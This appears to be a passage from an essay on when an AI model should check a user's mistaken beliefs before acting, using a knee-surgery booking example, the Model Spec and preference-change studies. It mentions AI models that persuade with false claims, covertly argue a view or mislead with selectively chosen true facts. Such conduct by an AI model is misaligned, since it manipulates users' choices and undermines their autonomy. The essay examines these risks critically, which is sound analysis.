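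A good human assistant who knew that the man was wrong about tennis would probably tell him, and would pay the deposit if he still wanted the operation. An assistant who said nothing would be careless to pay it and presumptuous to refuse. The proposal is therefore that an AI assistant should inform him rather than guess what he would want. How often an assistant should speak up is still an open question, and people who employ human assistants disagree about it too.

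### Conditions on changing someone's mind

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, start from the premise that AI systems will influence what people want whatever their designers do. They treat a person's preferences and beliefs as quantities that change during an interaction, and propose that a system may try to improve the person's well-being only within certain limits. One of these, which they call epistemic integrity, concerns factual error. For every belief *b* that affects what the person wants, the expected error after a step must be no larger than the error before it:

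E[error(*b*ₜ₊₁)] ≤ error(*b*ₜ)

The condition covers facts but not moral disagreements, and Kanwal and Tran advise caution where the evidence is poor. The condition would rule out the false claims that persuasive models made in the British experiments on political opinion. It would not require the assistant to correct the man's view of his knee, only to avoid making that view less accurate. Kanwal and Tran do say, however, that a system may help to reduce errors where reliable evidence exists.

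Another condition is reflective endorsement. The system fails if, looking back at some later time *T*, the person would much rather have had an alternative that was readily available. This is close to what a regret questionnaire measures, and it has a similar weakness, because the person judges by the preferences they hold at time *T*, which the system may have helped to form. The Hong Kong chatbot that changed people's moral judgments could therefore meet this condition.

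Kanwal and Tran therefore also limit how much and how fast a system may change someone's preferences, compared with a baseline such as minimal intervention or, in education, a human tutor. One problem with this limit, as written, is that it compares the average preference under the system with the average under the baseline. A system that was equally likely to push a person toward surgery or away from it would not change the average, so it would pass, much as a trial can miss switches in opposite directions.

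The limit on how fast preferences may change could also penalize an assistant for sharing a decisive fact. A traveler who learns that her ticket is for the wrong Washington will rightly change her mind completely and at once. Whether that counts as a change of preference depends on how researchers represent preferences. Kanwal and Tran leave that open, along with the size of the limits and the choice of baseline. They list things to measure, but no one could yet build an assistant from that list.

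### A change of mind or noise

If the man gives a different answer the second time, the facts may not be the reason. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney. Each session had 60 such pairs. Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session, with their details reordered so that people would not recognize them. The 404 people who completed at least three sessions departed from their own usual choice 6 to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. Answers were least stable for the hard pairs, where each patient had several points in their favor.

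That alone is enough to produce many switches. If a person gives their usual answer with probability *s*, two independent answers differ with probability 2*s*(1 − *s*), which is 11% for *s* = 0.94 and 32% for *s* = 0.80. These figures assume everyone is equally inconsistent, and people are probably more consistent in decisions about their own knees than in decisions about strangers' kidneys. Even so, an assistant that asked people twice, without giving them any information in between, would see some of them switch.

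Keswani and colleagues want AI systems to follow legitimate changes in people's preferences, such as those that come from reflection, and to ignore changes due to tiredness or inattention. They found that the two can look identical. Some people relied on fewer features of the patients as the sessions went on, which could mean that they had worked out what mattered to them or that they were bored. The researchers could not tell which from the choices alone, and conclude that they also need to know people's reasons.

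### OpenAI's rules for its models

Developers have begun to write down how their models should deal with this. OpenAI trains its models to follow the Model Spec, a public document on how they should behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI's announcement of the October 2026 version, says that models need to understand people's intentions and values as well as their specific instructions. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) quotes the company's summary of the main value, "understanding and helping people pursue what matters to them".

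*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the passage most relevant to the man's request. OpenAI rejects purely literal obedience because it fails in cases the user did not foresee. It also rejects a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants, because that would replace the user's judgment with the model's. The model should consider how the user might respond to relevant information or a chance to think, and it can raise these points, for example before the user sends an angry email. But it must not treat its forecast "as a decision the user has already made", so in effect it should inform the user and ask again.

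OpenAI gives a reason for leaving the decision with the user in *Our approach to the Model Spec*. The company writes that it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level" if it trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society.

日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes an example from the revised Model Spec. A user who once asked the assistant not to let them order sweets on impulse now asks it to order a lava cake. The assistant should ask whether this is an intended exception or whether the user would like to wait a little before deciding. Both ordering immediately and flatly refusing break the rules. Under the Spec, models also should not turn a request for help into an unwanted lecture, and they need explicit and specific permission for side effects that would burden the user much more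 than the request implied. If the man had said only "book the operation", the deposit might well have required such permission.

Mowshowitz complains that the answers to many of the new examples are too obvious to teach a model what to do in hard cases. The cake example is open to this complaint, because the user had already asked for help with that impulse. The man with the bad knee is a harder case, because he has never asked anyone to check his expectations. 日本時事新聞 notes that OpenAI acknowledges the models in its products do not yet fully follow the Spec.

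### One request, step by step

If the assistant decides to inform him, it should first record, in his own words, what he wants, how sure he is and why, before giving him any facts. Without this record, no one, including him, could tell later whether he had changed his mind. The record should also separate what he said from what the assistant inferred, as the Spec requires. His past choices may help show what he wants, since people are bad at describing it, but those choices could rest on the same mistaken belief.

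Next the assistant looks for the belief behind the preference. It has to ask, because people leave out important things, as many users did in the British trial of medical chatbots. It can ask what he expects the operation to do for him, and whether he would still want it if he never played singles again. If he says yes because he can hardly climb the stairs, his mistake about tennis doesn't affect the choice, and the assistant can mention it briefly or not at all. If he says no because the pain is bearable and he wants the operation only to play tennis, his choice depends on the mistake.

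The assistant should then give the facts on both sides, including the relief from pain, the alternatives to surgery, the long recovery, and the chance that a man of 58 will outlive his artificial joint. It should tell him how many patients like him return to singles tennis and how many don't, or admit that it has no good figure. Giving the number both ways slightly reduces the influence of wording on his choice. If a tested decision aid exists for his choice, the assistant would do better to show him that than to write its own.

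The assistant then asks again in the same words as the first time and makes both answers equally easy to give. If his answer has changed, it shows him his old and new preferences side by side and asks which one to act on and why. An answer like "I only wanted it for the tennis, so I'll try the exercises first" connects the change to a fact. If he can't give a reason, the change may be noise, and the assistant could suggest that he think about it overnight.

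He may want to wait in any case, because he can't get the deposit back and first answers sometimes change within weeks, as they did in the Boston dementia trial. But if he waits, his knee will go on hurting and the hospital may give the date to somebody else. The assistant can try to keep both options open, for example by asking the hospital to hold the date for a week without payment. Kanwal and Tran similarly recommend that the less certain a system is about what a person wants, the more it should preserve their options. The assistant is only offering the wait, so he can decline it.

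Finally the assistant does what he says. If he still wants the operation, it pays the deposit, however doubtful his tennis looks.

The assistant could also ask him some months later what he thinks of the decision. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a similar tool, a browser extension that asked people to rate a chatbot conversation just after it ended and again when an email or web page suggested that they had acted on the advice. Over two weeks, eight participants had 182 conversations, 71 of them with a follow-up. When people's trust in the answer changed, it mostly fell, and they attributed the change to checking other sources and seeing results. Eight people are too few to establish how often this happens, and an email or web page doesn't prove that someone acted on the advice. Still, larger follow-up studies would show how often people stand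 by their choices.

### When to interrupt

Nobody would put up with all of this before every purchase, so an assistant needs a rule for when to start. A simple one is to inform the person if

*q*[*eG* − (1 − *e*)*H*] > *c*

Here *q* is the chance that the facts will change the person's preference, and *e* is the chance that the person will endorse the change if it happens. *G* is the gain if they endorse it, *H* is the harm if they don't, and *c* is the burden of the interruption in time and annoyance. *G*, *H* and *c* are in the same units. The expression in brackets is the average value of a change in preference.

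Suppose that *q* is 0.13, *e* is 0.8, *G* and *H* are both 50, and *c* is 2. These values are invented, although 0.13 matches the drop in intentions in Australia. The average value of a switch is 0.8 × 50 − 0.2 × 50 = 30, and 0.13 × 30 = 3.9. That is more than 2, so informing the person pays. With a lower chance of endorsement, it stops paying:

| Chance of endorsement (*e*) | Left side | Inform? |
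|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5.2 | Yes |
| 0.8 | 3.9 | Yes |
| 0.7 | 2.6 | Yes |
| 0.6 | 1.3 | No |
| 0.5 | 0 | No |
| 0.4 | −1.3 | No |

The break-even value is (*c*/*q* + *H*) / (*G* + *H*), which is about 0.65 here. Below 0.5, the person would later disown most of the switches, so informing them would do more harm than good even if the interruption were no burden.

The rule explains why an assistant shouldn't inform people about a choice like lunch: if the chance of a switch is only 0.01, the left side falls to 0.3. The rule also shows how a delay can help. Suppose that *e* is 0.6, but that a week's wait lets people reverse some of the switches they would regret, which cuts *H* from 50 to 25. The left side becomes 0.13 × (30 − 10) = 2.6, and informing is worthwhile again, provided that the wait adds no more than 0.6 to the cost.

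The hardest number to find is *e*, because trials have seldom asked people whether they approve of a change in their preferences. The Australian interviews suggest that *e* may be lower than one would hope, since many women who had doubts about screening later decided they wanted it. Noise also lowers *e*, because people have little reason to stand by a switch that happened for no reason.

Estimates of these numbers should come from trials or follow-ups run by someone other than the assistant, not from its own conversations alone. A persuasive assistant would produce more switches, and the people it persuaded might well approve of them. Both *q* and *e* would then rise, and under the rule, the assistant would interrupt more often.

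The rule also doesn't count the benefit facts can have for people who don't change their choice. A man who learns about the recovery and still wants the operation can arrange three months of help at home. The rule also leaves out the harm to people who would rather not know, for whom an interruption is much worse than a moment's annoyance. An assistant could let people choose in advance which subjects they want it to raise.

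### Where the medical comparison breaks down

Much of the case for this procedure comes from trials of decision aids. Unlike a decision aid, an assistant selects facts during the conversation, so the evidence that a vetted booklet informs people well doesn't apply to what an assistant writes. This is a good reason to use existing aids where there are any, but researchers have tested aids for relatively few of the thousands of decisions people ask assistants to help with.

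An assistant also adapts to the person. This can be an improvement, because it can skip what the man already knows and go straight to tennis. But it could also learn that he responds to stories about infections and give him more of them. In the British political experiments, tailoring arguments to each person added little to a model's persuasiveness. That is mildly reassuring, but those models had only a few details about each person and one conversation, while an assistant may have years of emails.

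A patient typically uses a decision aid once, but an assistant that pushes slightly with every request could have a large effect over a year, even if no single conversation looked suspicious. In one study, eight weeks of covert argument about basic income had very little effect, though the assistant seldom raised the subject. Repetition could also make the warnings less effective, because people who see the same question before every purchase will probably learn to click through it.

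The makers of some decision aids may profit from what patients choose, but with an assistant the conflict of interest can be more direct. A company might earn a commission when the man books the operation, or lose a customer if the assistant annoys him. If so, the assistant should at least tell him about the conflict before giving him facts about the choice, although people can still be persuaded by a chatbot they know is arguing for one side.

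Speed may be the difference that receives the least attention. The Australian women had months to reconsider, so a preference that didn't last did little harm. An assistant that acts at once would remove that time, so it would cancel appointments or arrange operations because of feelings that soon pass. The delay in the procedure restores some of the time to reconsider.

### Paternalism

An adult who has given an assistant a clear instruction may resent being asked whether he has thought it through, since he may have spent a year thinking about it. He could object that the assistant has put itself in charge of deciding when his reasons are good enough.

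John Stuart Mill considered a similar case in *On Liberty* (1859), in which a man is about to cross a bridge known to be unsafe. If there is no time to warn him, Mill thought others may pull him back, since he does not want to fall into the river. But if the bridge is only risky, they should warn him and let him decide, because only he can judge whether crossing is worth the risk. An operation that may not get a man back to tennis is like the risky bridge, so Mill's argument supports an assistant that tells him the odds and then pays the deposit, rather than one that refuses to pay.

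Informing people therefore doesn't take the decision away from them, but asking "are you sure?" could still push them towards a different one. The man may take the question as a sign that the assistant disapproves, just as some of the Denver patients may have taken the survival figure as a hint. This would be worse if the assistant questioned people who booked operations but never those who cancelled them. The same rule should apply to both, and a developer could test whether it does by counting how often the assistant interrupts each kind of request.

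Booking the operation without comment isn't neutral either, because it leaves the man with whatever he has picked up from friends and the hospital's advertising. The objection seems right about small matters and about people who have said they don't want to be asked, but it is weak when someone is about to do something costly and permanent because of a belief he would want corrected.

### Misleading people with true facts

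An assistant can also mislead someone without telling a single lie. Suppose that the man scores the operation as 100 times the chance of success minus 100 times the chance of a serious complication, and wants it if the score is above 50. He overestimates both chances. (The figures are again invented.)

| What he believes | Success | Complication | Score | Wants it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any facts | 90% | 30% | 60 | Yes |
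| After learning both true figures | 70% | 5% | 65 | Yes |
| After learning only the chance of success | 70% | 30% | 40 | No |

If the assistant corrects only the first figure, the patient turns down an operation that he wanted before and would want if he knew everything relevant, even though everything he heard was true. The assistant would satisfy Kanwal and Tran's condition on factual error, because one of his beliefs has become more accurate and the other is no less accurate. It might also satisfy reflective endorsement, since he may never learn what he missed and could remain glad that he refused.

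One reply is that a selection of accurate facts is fair only if no other important fact would reverse the choice. An assistant can test for this before it acts by asking the person to estimate the chance of each main outcome. The man would then say 30% for complications, and the omission would be obvious. Somebody still has to decide which outcomes are important, as the dispute over the Australian booklet showed, but an outcome is much harder to leave out when the assistant has to ask about it.

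This works only if the assistant asks honestly, and a company with a stake in the answer might not want it to. Outside auditors could check by giving randomly chosen users the same facts in a different order or from a different source, then comparing their choices with other users' choices. Researchers rarely do this in medicine because each extra version needs hundreds more patients. A company with millions of users could do it in an afternoon, so getting the company to let outsiders run the test and publish the results is harder than running it.
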